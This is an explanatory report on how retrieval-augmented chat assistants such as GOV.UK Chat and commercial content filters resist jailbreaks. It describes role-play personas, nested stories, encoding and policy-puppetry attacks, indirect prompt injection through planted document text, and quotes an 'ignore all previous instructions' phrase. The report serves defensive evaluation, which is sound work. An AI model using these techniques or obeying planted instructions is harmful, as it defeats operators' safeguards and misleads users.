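# How well retrieval-augmented chat assistants resist jailbreaks: role-play, policy puppetry and encoding attacks against content filters

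## How a retrieval-augmented assistant works and where its filters sit

A retrieval-augmented assistant is a chat system that searches a collection of documents and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which writes an answer from them. The technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Organisations choose it when answers have to follow their own documents, especially when those documents change often, because they can update the collection without retraining the model.

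Many of these assistants also run content filters, which are checks outside the answering model that pass or block text. An input filter checks the user's message, and an output filter checks the model's answer. Engineers also call these filters guardrails, safeguards or moderation. They exist partly because of jailbreaks, which are inputs that a user designs to make an assistant produce what its rules forbid. Whether a jailbreak succeeds depends on the kind of attack, the design of the filter and the passages that the search retrieves for the model.

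GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about topics such as tax, benefits and driving, is a good example because its operators have published a lot about how it works. The Government Digital Service (GDS), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built the first prototype in July 2023. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes that early version, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and was open to 1,000 invited users. Two public pilots followed, on the web from November 2024 and in the GOV.UK phone app in October 2025. GDS gave all app users access on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and announced the launch on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had used it and it had handled more than 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*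 (2026), published in August, still uses the word "experimental".

Three documents describe how GOV.UK Chat works, but not all cover the same version. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record dated 7 October 2025, covers the version used in the app pilot, which DSIT capped at 2,000 users for four weeks and which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), an engineering post published in May 2026, recounts the work that led to that version. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* (2026), a page for developers last updated on 22 April 2026, documents the filters after the service had opened to all app users. The description below combines all three, and some details may have changed between October 2025 and April 2026.

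### One question through GOV.UK Chat

Suppose a parent types "How can I apply for free childcare?", a question from the screenshots in GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The system first checks for personal data, without using a language model. It compares the question with regular expressions, which are patterns that describe the form of a piece of text. For example, characters on either side of an @ sign with no spaces look like an email address, and sixteen digits in a row look like a card number. If any pattern matches, the system rejects the question and tells the user. The childcare question matches nothing, so the system saves it and continues. This check takes little compute and is predictable, but it can't take meaning into account. DSIT recognises that personal data may get past it, and relies on a check of the answer, several steps later, to catch what is left.

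For the jailbreak check, GDS's software sends the question to a language model, in a separate call from the one that will write the answer, and the model returns pass or fail. GDS also says an input filter might look for attempts to expose the assistant's prompts, the standing instructions that its staff write for the model. In January 2025 GDS decided to publish most of the system's code but keep the prompts in a private repository. GDS's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that GDS's own jailbreak tests had shown that an attacker who could see the prompts would gain a significant advantage. The public therefore knows what the check returns, but not what makes a question fail.

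A language model also sorts the question by intent, a step that GDS calls question routing. "Hi, how are you?" counts as a greeting. A request for advice gets a separate response because the assistant does not try to give advice, and an ambiguous question may get a clarifying question. The model classes the childcare question as one that government guidance can answer, so it goes on to the search. GDS lists protection against harmful or irrelevant queries among the purposes of routing, so the router is in practice a filter, although GDS does not count it among its guardrails. GDS does not say whether routing happens before or after the jailbreak check, which would matter when working out which of the two had stopped a given attack.

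Retrieval then begins with an embedding model, here Amazon's Titan, which turns the question into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system has already done the same for the documents. According to DSIT, the site holds more than 700,000 pages; GDS removes whole categories of document that are likely to contain personal data, which leaves about 100,000 pages, and splits these at their headings into roughly 700,000 pieces. (By the launch in May 2026, GDS put the figure at 80,000 pages.) The search finds the pieces whose numbers are closest to the question's, so a parent who writes "help with nursery fees" can reach a page about childcare support. A second ranking then favours current and authoritative types of document, using weights that GDS's data scientists worked out with its content designers.

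The best pieces become the retrieved passages, which the system places in the model's input alongside the question, each with a description of its page and the headings above it. In its standing instructions, GDS tells the model to answer only from GOV.UK guidance and to ignore what it learned in training. If the passages cover only part of the question, the model gives a partial answer and refers the user to the most relevant guidance. The restriction to GOV.UK guidance is strong in ordinary use, but it is only an instruction. Claude Sonnet 4 still has what it learned in training, and a jailbreak is an attempt to make it draw on that.

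Before the parent sees the answer, another call to a language model checks it against a numbered list of rules on matters such as personal information, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. The call returns either a clean result or the numbers of the rules that the answer breaks. GDS decided on this check in July 2024, after red teaming, or deliberate attempts to break the system, exposed problems that the team did not believe it could fix by rewording its prompts. GDS's *Output guardrails* (2024) records three options. A separate call for each rule would have been easier to inspect and adjust. A single call for all the rules would have been faster and cheaper, but with the risk that one long, complicated prompt would fail. Training a special model would have needed a large set of examples. With a pilot approaching, the team chose the single call, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.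 Its main concern about live use was false positives, which are harmless answers that the check wrongly blocks. Missed violations seemed tolerable in a closed pilot.

Once the answer passes, the parent receives it with links to the pages behind it. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average during the pilots. GDS would like to show the beginning of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, because users preferred this, but it would have to redesign some filters that can only check a complete answer.

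GDS describes two kinds of guardrail, one for what the user writes and one for what the model writes, but none for the retrieved passages. This gap is probably small for the GDS assistant, because every passage comes from the government's own website and GDS has already removed unsuitable documents. An assistant that searches customer emails or the open web has no such protection.

### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

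*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak in terms of a request P for something that a model has been trained to refuse. The attacker submits a modified request P′, and the attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic response to the original P. Suppose an assistant has a rule against naming the colour of a certain door. P is the plain question about the colour, which the assistant refuses, and P′ is any rewording of it. If the assistant replies to P′ with a lecture on the history of paint, the attack has failed, or at best has an unclear result. If it names a colour, the attack has succeeded even if the colour is wrong, since Wei and colleagues scored only whether the model got past its refusal. The attacker has the same access as an ordinary user, who can chat with the model but cannot see its internals or change the operator's instructions. The attacker can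 read each reply before writing the next attempt.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document that the assistant will read, so the person typing the question may be innocent. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications they built on GPT-4. Retrieval-augmented assistants are vulnerable because the operator's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages all reach the model as text. Retrieval, in their account, blurs the line between data and instructions. For example, somebody could add a sentence to a paint catalogue directing any assistant that reads it to recommend one brand. A customer who asks for a good white would then get a planted answer. An attacker could put such a sentence on a public web page for a search to find,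 or slip it into a private document collection.

Greshake and colleagues remarked in 2023 that some systems did not apply their input filters to retrieved text. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) argues that a detector needs to examine retrieved passages and tool output as well as the user's messages. If the hostile text is in a retrieved document, a filter that checks only the user's question will find nothing suspicious in the request for a good white. In a jailbreak, the documents are benign and the hostile text is in the user's message, where an input filter can at least examine it. The presence of benign documents can still change how readily a model refuses.

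People use the word jailbreak for two different failures. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), written for the first public pilot, defines jailbreaking as manipulating a model into producing inappropriate or harmful content. A year later DSIT defined it as getting the assistant to produce anything outside its intended use. Under the second definition, a user who gets GOV.UK Chat to write a harmless limerick about cheese has jailbroken it. The two failures call for different filters. Rules about illegal advice and political rhetoric will let the limerick through, but the router should stop it because no government guidance answers the request. Even harmless off-topic answers can embarrass a public body, so GDS has reason to care about both failures. But a success rate for one is weak evidence about the other, so anyone comparing figures from two assistants needs to know which failure the testers counted.

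### What GDS reports about jailbreaks

Staff from across government attacked the first version of GDS's assistant before the public saw it. In a reply to a reader under the report on that experiment, GDS's lead data scientist, Matthew Gregory, described the underlying model as "quite robust" but said the testers had found some exploits, against which the team built safeguards. Before the 2024 pilot, GDS acknowledged that it had encountered jailbreaks in internal testing and that they remained possible.

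For the 2025 version, GDS had help from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, and also commissioned a security test called an IT Health Check. DSIT says both showed overall resilience, but neither could guarantee that every jailbreak attempt would fail. This is consistent with AISI's finding, reported by Computer Weekly, that it could bypass the protections of every system it had tested. Over successive generations of models, however, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours. Neither GDS nor DSIT has published an attack success rate or a list of the attacks tried in the tests of GOV.UK Chat.

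GDS reports that users made 508 attempts to jailbreak the assistant during the two public pilots, and that the filters prevented all of them. The web pilot received 23,838 questions and the app pilot 2,670, so there was about one attempt for every 52 questions. A minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, had already told Parliament in a written answer that the October 2025 pilot stopped every attempt (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Her department runs the service, so her answer is not independent confirmation.

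None of the 508 attempts succeeded, which is a good result, but it is hard to know how good. If GDS had recorded every attempt and the attempts were independent draws from one pool, the true success rate would be below about 0.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Both assumptions are doubtful. GDS does not explain how it recognised an attempt or who judged that it had failed, and a count based on the filters' alarms would miss any attack that raised none. GDS staff did read samples of the conversations, including 1,084 questions with their answers from the web pilot, so they might have noticed a flagrant success. The app review covered 1,338 questions within the assistant's scope, where jailbreaks are unlikely to appear.

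Assuming that attempts are independent is no safer, because curious members of the public tend to repeat the same well-known tricks and a determined attacker learns from each refusal. GDS also uses the narrower definition, counting only inappropriate or harmful responses, so its figure leaves out the cheese limericks. GDS doesn't break the count down by type of attack, so evidence on how the types compare has to come from researchers' tests on other systems.

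### Three kinds of attack and two explanations from 2023

Three families of jailbreak recur in those tests. Role-play framing places the request inside a persona, story or scene, so the forbidden answer looks like fiction. Policy puppetry makes the request look like a configuration or policy file, so the model treats it as rules it has to follow. An encoding attack disguises the wording with a cipher, character substitution or a similar transformation that the model can undo.

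Wei and colleagues offered two explanations of why such attacks work, and later researchers still start from them. Both are based on how companies train chat models. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous and varied collection, then learns to follow instructions, and then learns through safety training to refuse certain requests.

The first explanation is competing objectives. Each stage of training gives the model something like an aim, and an attacker can write a request that sets those aims against each other. Wei and colleagues cite a role-play jailbreak, widely circulated at the time, that gave ChatGPT dense instructions for playing a character without restrictions. The forbidden request is presented as part of the role, so the model can't refuse it without dropping the character and going against its training to follow instructions. On this account, the model may detect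 that the request is forbidden but still comply, because its tendency to follow instructions is stronger than its tendency to refuse.

The second, mismatched generalisation, arises because the text in the first stage is far larger and more diverse than the examples in safety training, so a model picks up abilities that safety training doesn't cover. *Jailbroken* gives the example of Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as ordinary letters and digits. Large models learned to read it from the web, but their safety training probably contained few or no requests in that form. Such a model can decode and answer a question about the colour of the door without the question ever resembling anything it has learned to refuse.

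To test the two ideas, Wei and colleagues designed new attacks based on each and tried them on the leading models of early 2023, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming material, and another 317 that they had not looked at while designing the attacks. The new attacks succeeded on over 96 per cent of the requests, and on all 32 from the companies' material. Some control tests linked this success to the proposed causes. When the researchers reversed the instructions in one attack based on competing objectives, GPT-4 produced no forbidden content for any request in the set. In the Base64 attacks, encoding the question mattered more than asking for an encoded answer, as one would expect if the problem is what the model recognises.

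Those models are long out of date, so the percentages are only of historical interest. The explanations have lasted better, but they are still hypotheses. If an attack designed from a theory works, that is evidence for the theory, but other theories might have suggested the same attack. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two explanations "a prominent hypothesis", says the causes of jailbreaks are still insufficiently understood, and proposes a finer division. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalisation from experiments that combine several attack techniques.

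*Jailbroken*, by Wei and colleagues, recommends "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. If a filter cannot interpret text that the model can, an attacker can use such text to get messages past the filter. GOV.UK Chat has checks at both ends of that scale. Its check for personal data only detects patterns on a fixed list, while its jailbreak and answer checks use a language model. For the 2025 version, DSIT lists only one model, Claude Sonnet 4, for routing questions, writing answers and checking them. The checker ought therefore to be able to interpret whatever the answering model can. It also only has to classify text, not respond helpfully to it, which probably makes it less vulnerable to attacks that exploit competing objectives. However, any gaps in Claude Sonnet 4's safety training could affect both the answering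 and the checking.

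## How content filters decide, and what their mistakes cost

A content filter can miss harmful text or flag harmless text. Any jailbreak test has to count both errors, because a filter that blocks everything would stop every attack but be useless. How often a filter makes each error depends on how it classifies text and where its operator sets the threshold for flagging it.

### What each kind of filter reads and returns

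The simplest filters compare characters with a list. Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters sold by Amazon Web Services (AWS), includes one that blocks exact matches to words or phrases the operator has listed, such as competitors' names, according to AWS's *Create your guardrail*. An operator who wanted to stop an assistant from naming a door's colour could list the common colour words. The filter would then block an innocent question about red tape, but let through an answer that called the door the shade of a ripe tomato. Staff can at least see exactly which entry caused a block.

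A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to tell harmful text from harmless text. PromptGuard, a small model from Meta, takes a message and returns the probabilities that it is benign, an injection or a jailbreak. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes classifiers for four kinds of harm (violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm), plus an optional yes-or-no classifier for jailbreak risk. Such classifiers can recognise wording that nobody put on a list, but they can only use the categories they were trained on. Adding a category, such as the colour of the door, would require collecting examples and training the classifier again.

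Meta's researchers built Llama Guard partly to overcome that limit. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) objected that the moderation tools of the time enforced fixed policies, relied on small models and did not distinguish between a user asking for something and an assistant providing it. They further trained Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on about three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses.

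Llama Guard's input contains an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the format for the verdict. Like any language model, it computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It is trained to begin its verdict with "safe" or "unsafe", so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token serves as a score. After "unsafe", it lists the numbers of the violated categories. So that the model would judge only by the listed categories, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated categories from some training examples and relabelled those examples as safe. An operator can therefore add a new category to the input without retraining the model, although a category absent from training may work less well.

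A general chat model can also act as a content filter without special training if the operator gives it a set of rules, as GDS does for the answer check in GOV.UK Chat. The model writes its verdict as an ordinary reply and can draw on its general knowledge of language, including slang, other languages and some ciphers. But the verdict is often just yes or no, without a score that the operator could use to make the filter stricter or more lenient.

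Reasoning models work through a case before giving a verdict. OpenAI's o3 is a general-purpose example, and researchers have also trained reasoning models specifically as filters. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) presents one, ARBITER, and tests it on jailbreaks and on harmless prompts that contain alarming words. A follow-up, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), moves the reasoning from written text into the model's internal computation. It reports fewer false positives than ARBITER on the harmless prompts, so at least some of the benefit does not depend on writing the reasoning out.

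Larger and more general models are not always better filters. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters from 17 developers. The general models all received the same prompt, while the specialised filters ran in their own formats. The best filters of each class detected 93 to 96 per cent of plainly harmful requests and answers, with no significant difference between the classes, and the typical specialised filter was about five times faster. The general models did better on jailbreaks, with a higher median detection rate on three of the four datasets and a lower median false positive rate. They were also slower, and the closed models from leading companies cost ten to a hundred times as much. Within a family of models, greater capability did not predict better detection, although newer or larger models produced fewer false positives.

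The reversal fits the argument in *Jailbroken* that a filter should be as sophisticated as the model it protects. A small classifier may match a large model on plainly worded requests, but not on disguised ones.

### Thresholds and severity levels

Most trained filters give each text a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

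Commercial services usually offer a few named settings instead of a number, and the names can mislead. "High" is the most lenient setting in Google's Model Armor but the strictest in Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. In Model Armor, it refers to confidence, so the filter flags only text that is almost certainly a violation, while "Low and above" flags text with even a slight sign of one. In Bedrock Guardrails, it refers to the strength of the filter. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* says that a high-strength filter blocks content it has classed as harmful with high, medium or low confidence.

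Microsoft's four harm categories are graded by severity rather than confidence. A filter might be certain that a sentence is an insult and still rate the insult as mild. Microsoft grades text as safe, low, medium or high, and the operator chooses the level at which flagging begins. A threshold of "Low" flags everything from low severity upwards, while "High" flags only the most severe content. Microsoft's documentation labels "Low" the least restrictive setting and "High" the most restrictive, which appears to be backwards. An operator who trusted these labels could choose "High" to strengthen the protection and switch off most of it instead.

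Microsoft sets the threshold for all four categories at medium by default. The jailbreak check has no severity level and applies only to prompts. It returns two true-or-false values, one for whether it detected an attack and one for whether it filtered the message, because an operator can choose to record attacks without blocking them. Google offers a similar choice and advises operators to start with recording only, then use the logs to decide what to block.

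### What three commercial services claim to detect

The documentation for Microsoft's Prompt Shields, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and Google Model Armor divides attacks differently.

| Service | Attacks by the user | Instructions hidden in documents | A stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | Attempts to change the system's rules; invented conversation turns; role-play; encoding | A separate check for documents | Training and testing in eight languages |
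| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Jailbreaks; prompt injection; attempts to extract the operator's instructions (Standard tier only) | Not a listed attack type | On some calls, no check unless the developer tags the user's text |
| Google Model Armor | Prompt injection and jailbreaks, as one category | Screens text in PDF, Word and other files | Judges each message alone and does not decode encoded text |

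Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* is the most specific and names two of this report's three kinds of attack, role-play and encoding. None of the three services lists policy puppetry by name. The nearest category is Microsoft's "attempt to change system rules", which covers requests to ignore instructions or to act as a new assistant without limits. The classifier may or may not treat a prompt written as a policy file as such a request.

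AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that this kind of attack is hard to filter because an operator's legitimate instructions and a user's attempt to replace them can look almost identical. Both tell the model what it is and how to behave. AWS has developers put tags around the user's text so that the filter checks only that text and not the operator's instructions. On two of the calls that developers use to send text to a model, the filter checks nothing if the tags are missing, so a developer could switch it on and still have no protection from it.

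The companies also differ on encoded text. Microsoft lists ciphers and character transformations among the attacks Prompt Shields recognises, while Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* states that the service doesn't decode Base64, hexadecimal or ciphertext. AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that Amazon deliberately lets encoded input through and checks the answer instead, partly because decoding everything would flag harmless product codes and technical documents.

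These descriptions all cover what the filters are for but include no detection rates. Microsoft warns that Prompt Shields may miss attacks and flag legitimate prompts, and tells developers to add further checks. To find out how often either error occurs, an operator has to test the service or use someone else's tests.

### Six filters and 417 pairs of prompts

Until recently, most jailbreak researchers tested the answering model without filters. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested jailbreaks with filters in place. They merged five public collections of test prompts and removed those that overlapped in meaning, which left 417 harmful prompts in ten categories. They paired each with a harmless prompt on the same topic. For instance, a request for instructions to make a weapon was paired with a request for the history of that weapon's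 technology.

The team then applied ten published attacks to seven answering models, though not every attack to every model. Five of the models were small ones with public weights, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. They represent the whole system with one formula, in which P is the user's prompt and LLM is the answering model:

Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

The inner Filter in the formula checks the input, and the outer one checks the output. Xin and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if both filters let the text through and a judge, here GPT-4, decides that the answer meets the harmful goal.

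Three of the six filters have come up already: Llama Guard, PromptGuard and o3. The researchers asked o3 whether the text described harmful behaviour and requested a yes or no with an explanation, but gave it almost no rules for deciding. The fourth filter was OpenAI's moderation service, which scores text for several kinds of harm. The fifth, InjecGuard, is a small classifier designed not to react to trigger words alone. The sixth, GradSafe, pairs the prompt with a compliant reply such as "Sure" and calculates how a language model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. Jailbreak prompts tend to produce a recognisable pattern of changes. GradSafe needs access to a model's internals and can check only inputs.

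Xin and colleagues report two main measures for each filter. The detection rate is the share of harmful samples the filter flags, calculated separately for inputs and outputs. The pass rate is the share it flags at neither stage. For example, if a filter flags 60 of 100 harmful prompts on input and 30 of the answers on output, and 20 samples are flagged at both stages, it has flagged 70 different samples and the pass rate is 30 per cent.

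The pass rate includes some failed attacks, so it is not an attack success rate. If the input filter misses a jailbreak and the answering model refuses it, the output filter will not flag the refusal, and the sample counts as a pass. DrAttack, one of the attacks, splits a request into innocuous fragments that the model must reassemble. Against Llama 3.1 it succeeded 9 per cent of the time with no filter, yet its pass rate with OpenAI's moderation service was 42 per cent. The main tables omit the number an operator would most like to know, which is the share of attacks that beat both filters and produced a harmful answer.

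Before turning to jailbreaks, we look at how the filters treated the 834 prompts in their ordinary wording. The true positive rate is the share of undisguised harmful prompts that a filter flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flagged.

| Filter | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| o3 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| GradSafe | 0.97 | 0.12 |
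| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| InjecGuard | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| PromptGuard | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Llama Guard strikes the best balance here between catching harmful prompts and passing harmless ones. It caught about 12 fewer of the 417 harmful prompts than o3, but wrongly flagged about 33 fewer of the harmless ones. False positive rates of 0.05 and 0.06 differ by about four prompts, which is too few to rank the filters with those rates. InjecGuard's low detection rate is a less serious failing than it looks, because its developers designed it to recognise attempts to override instructions, which a bluntly harmful question may not contain.

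PromptGuard flagged every prompt, harmful or not, possibly because of how Xin and colleagues set it up. They added its "injection" and "jailbreak" scores and flagged any text whose total reached 0.99. An ordinary request is an instruction to the model, so the injection score may have been high for every prompt. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports a false positive rate of only 0.6 per cent for PromptGuard on a different set of harmless prompts, which also suggests that the problem is not inherent to the filter.

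### Does at least one filter catch nearly every attack?

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly all the jailbreak techniques they tested, and that earlier research may therefore have overestimated the threat. PromptGuard's results are not evidence for this conclusion, even though its detection rates on jailbreaks were mostly close to 1.00, because a filter that flags every harmless prompt as well would get the same rates without being able to tell the two apart.

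The conclusion holds without PromptGuard, but only because of o3, whose pass rate was at most 0.09 for any combination of attack and answering model. The four remaining filters did much worse. In the PAIR attack, one language model writes jailbreaks for another and revises them after each reply. When the target was GPT-4o, the four filters' pass rates for PAIR ranged from 0.47 to 0.50. Llama Guard had caught 96 per cent of the harmful prompts in plain wording, but on input it flagged only 38 per cent of the PAIR versions. For DrAttack, the best of the four filters had a pass rate between 0.17 and 0.29, depending on the answering model. Some of those passes were failed attacks, for the reason given above, so the rates are upper limits on the harm.

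One reasoning model, o3, caught nearly all of these attacks but also flagged 14 per cent of closely matched harmless prompts. This is still a strong result, but it doesn't show whether o3 recognised the harmful request or just the strange form of the prompt, because the harmless prompts in the test had no disguise. Waibl and colleagues put the same disguises on 100 harmless requests as on 620 harmful ones, which makes it possible to separate these two explanations.

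The tables also contain errors. A pass rate can't be higher than the share of samples that the input filter missed. For PAIR against GPT-4o, PromptGuard's detection rate on input is 0.99, so its pass rate should be at most 0.01, but the table lists 0.29. Some rows also repeat figures. CodeChameleon is an attack that hides a request in encrypted text and supplies code to decrypt it. Its results for Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B differ for OpenAI's moderation service, but all 14 figures for the other five filters match to two decimal places. The average pass rate is also listed as 0.31 for both models, although the Qwen figures average 0.29.

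The GPT-4o results contain a similar case, in which ten figures are the same for two different attacks. One attack searches for an effective string of characters to add to the prompt, and the other, ReNeLLM, rewrites the request and nests it inside a harmless task. At least one of the shared figures must be wrong for the first attack. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 76 per cent of that attack's prompts on input, so its pass rate can be at most 0.24, but the table gives 0.39. Copying mistakes are the most likely explanation. They don't affect the table of results on ordinary prompts, and they would have to be far more widespread to overturn the finding about o3, but they make it unsafe to rely on a single cell for a particular attack, filter and model.

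It is also unclear which model versions Xin and colleagues used. They describe Llama Guard as a Llama 2 model but link to Llama Guard 3, and the heading above the prompt for o3 names o1, an earlier OpenAI model.

Xin and colleagues give each filter's time per sample in seconds in their table, but give the same numbers in milliseconds in their text: 0.028 for Llama Guard, 0.455 for OpenAI's moderation service, 7.22 for o3 and 40.67 for GradSafe. Seconds must be right for o3, since a reasoning model can't write out its thoughts in seven thousandths of a second. At that speed, checking both input and output with o3 would have added about two thirds to GOV.UK Chat's average answer time of 10.7 seconds. At the reported price of $0.0096 a sample, 100,000 questions a day would cost $960 a day. Xin and colleagues say that most filters add little overhead, which is true of Llama Guard but hard to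 accept for o3 in a live chat.

### When almost every question is harmless

Half of the prompts in the test set were harmful. On a real service the proportion is usually tiny, so a larger share of the filter's flags will be wrong. Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 questions a day, 100 of them harmful, and its input filter performs as Llama Guard did in the test, flagging 96 per cent of harmful prompts and 6 per cent of harmless ones. The filter will catch 96 of the harmful questions and miss four, but it will also flag 5,994 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 96 of the 6,090 flags, or about one in 63, will be correct.

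In general, if p is the proportion of questions that are harmful, the share of flags that are correct is

p × TPR ÷ (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With p at one half, as in the test, the formula gives 94 per cent for Llama Guard. With p at one in a thousand it gives 1.6 per cent, although the filter is exactly the same. The more sensitive o3 would find three more harmful questions a day and wrongly flag 13,986.

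The effect of those mistakes depends on what the system does after a flag. If it blocks the message, nearly 6,000 people a day with ordinary questions get a refusal, and some will give up on the assistant. If it sends the message to staff for review, at a minute per message, the flags will take about 100 hours of work a day. If it only keeps a record, the mistakes do little immediate harm, but the harmful questions go through too.

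The same filter's flags are more often correct on a service where a larger share of questions are attacks. During the GOV.UK Chat pilots, about one question in 52 was a jailbreak attempt. At that rate, nearly a quarter of the flags would be correct. Pilots probably attract unusually many people who want to try to break the system, so the proportion of attempts may fall once the service is no longer new.

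The false positive rate of 0.06 probably overstates how often the filter would flag harmless requests in everyday use. Xin and colleagues chose harmless prompts that share topics, and often alarming words, with harmful ones. This is a good test of whether a filter responds to the meaning of a request or only to its vocabulary. Their examples of false positives include historical questions about weapons and atrocities. But most people who use a government assistant ask about childcare or driving licences, and those questions contain much less that could trigger a filter.

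Tests with other harmless prompts found lower rejection rates. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.83 per cent, even though 1,000 of them came from a collection designed to provoke needless refusals. GradSafe rejected three of the same prompts, or 0.17 per cent, compared with 12 per cent in the test by Xin and colleagues. *GuardrailAgent* reports 0.1 per cent for Llama Guard 4 and 2.2 per cent for OpenAI's moderation service. The next table applies three of these rates to the same 100,000 questions and generously assumes that the filter still catches 96 of the 100 harmful ones.

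| False positive rate | Test prompts | Wrong flags a day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Matched to harmful prompts | 5,994 | 1.6% |
| 1.83% | Mixed, many designed to provoke refusals | About 1,830 | 5% |
| 0.1% | *GuardrailAgent*'s harmless set | About 100 | 49% |

Even at the lowest rate, about half of the flags are wrong. The rates come from different versions of Llama Guard and different prompts, so the table shows how much they can vary, but a particular operator can't use it to predict which rate to expect. Not every model has a low rate. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 moderation models and finds that some, including Llama Guard 2 and Google's ShieldGemma family, wrongly flag safe content much more often than they miss unsafe content.

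For some organisations, the matched prompts may be the more realistic test. A poisons helpline, a military museum or a charity for victims of abuse would routinely receive questions about dangerous subjects, nearly all of them innocent. Waibl and colleagues left borderline cases out of their set of plain requests, so their false positive rates on it may understate what such organisations would see. The best test set is a sample of the questions the operator's own users ask, ideally with the retrieved passages if the filter will process them, since these can change its output.

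The 96 correct flags may also prevent fewer than 96 harmful answers, because modern models refuse many harmful requests without a filter. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a defence should be measured by the security it adds to the model's own refusals. If the answering model would have refused 90 of the 100 harmful questions, the filter can prevent at most ten harmful answers a day, and the operator has to decide whether preventing those ten justifies the 5,994 wrong flags.

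## Role-play: forbidden requests inside personas and stories

People trying to jailbreak a chat assistant often start by giving it a role to play. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues had 48 master's students in Rome attack Minerva, a small Italian language model, and sorted the resulting 1,364 conversations by technique. About half (696) used an invented persona or scenario. In two of the tasks, students had to make Minerva reveal a hidden word or break an arbitrary restriction that the researchers had put in its instructions.

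### Personas, scenes and stories within stories

A user might tell the door assistant to play Max, a decorator who has no rules and keeps no secrets, and then ask Max about the door. The model has to weigh its rule against the instruction to stay in character. The prompt gives an input filter clear evidence of the attack, because the user has to say that the rules no longer apply. Some filters flag such statements even when the request is harmless. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) report in *GLiGuard* that their small filter flagged a harmless prompt that told the model to ignore all previous instructions and act as an experienced marketer.

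A user can set up a fictional scene without announcing it, for example by asking for a short story in which a girl comes home from school and stops to look at her front door. The model's rule then competes with an ordinary request for creative writing, where vivid detail is welcome and a rule about a real door may not seem to apply. The input filter receives a story request that may not mention colour. Among the harmful prompts their filter had missed, Zaratiana and colleagues found several elaborate stories or personas. They suggest that the length and sophistication of the narrative diluted the signs of harm.

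In a story within a story, a girl might open a book about a detective who describes a door in his notebook. Each layer gives the model more to keep consistent and makes the forbidden detail look like the detective's words instead of the assistant's. The filter has to detect that the user wants the innermost description. But ordinary questions rarely need this much nesting, so the structure itself can be a sign of an attack.

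A user can also build up a role over several turns, first asking the model to play a decorator, then asking about his street, his house and finally what he bought at the paint shop. By then, the model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier answers competes with the rule. A filter that checks each message separately, as Google's Model Armor does, has only a question about shopping to judge, while one that checks the whole conversation can detect where the questions are leading. The closest attack in the tests by Xin and colleagues is Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and escalates by referring back to the model's replies, with or without a role. It succeeded in 43 per cent of cases against GPT-4o, but Llama Guard flagged 95 per cent of the inputs, because the harm was visible by the end of the conversation.

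### Does the model miss the harm?

Role-play could work by making harmful requests harder for a model to distinguish from harmless ones, or by weakening the refusal that would normally follow. To investigate this, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, examined the internal states of four open models. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and in the same form, and placed both in the same role-play text. Since only the request differed, the average difference in a model's internal states showed how strongly the model distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

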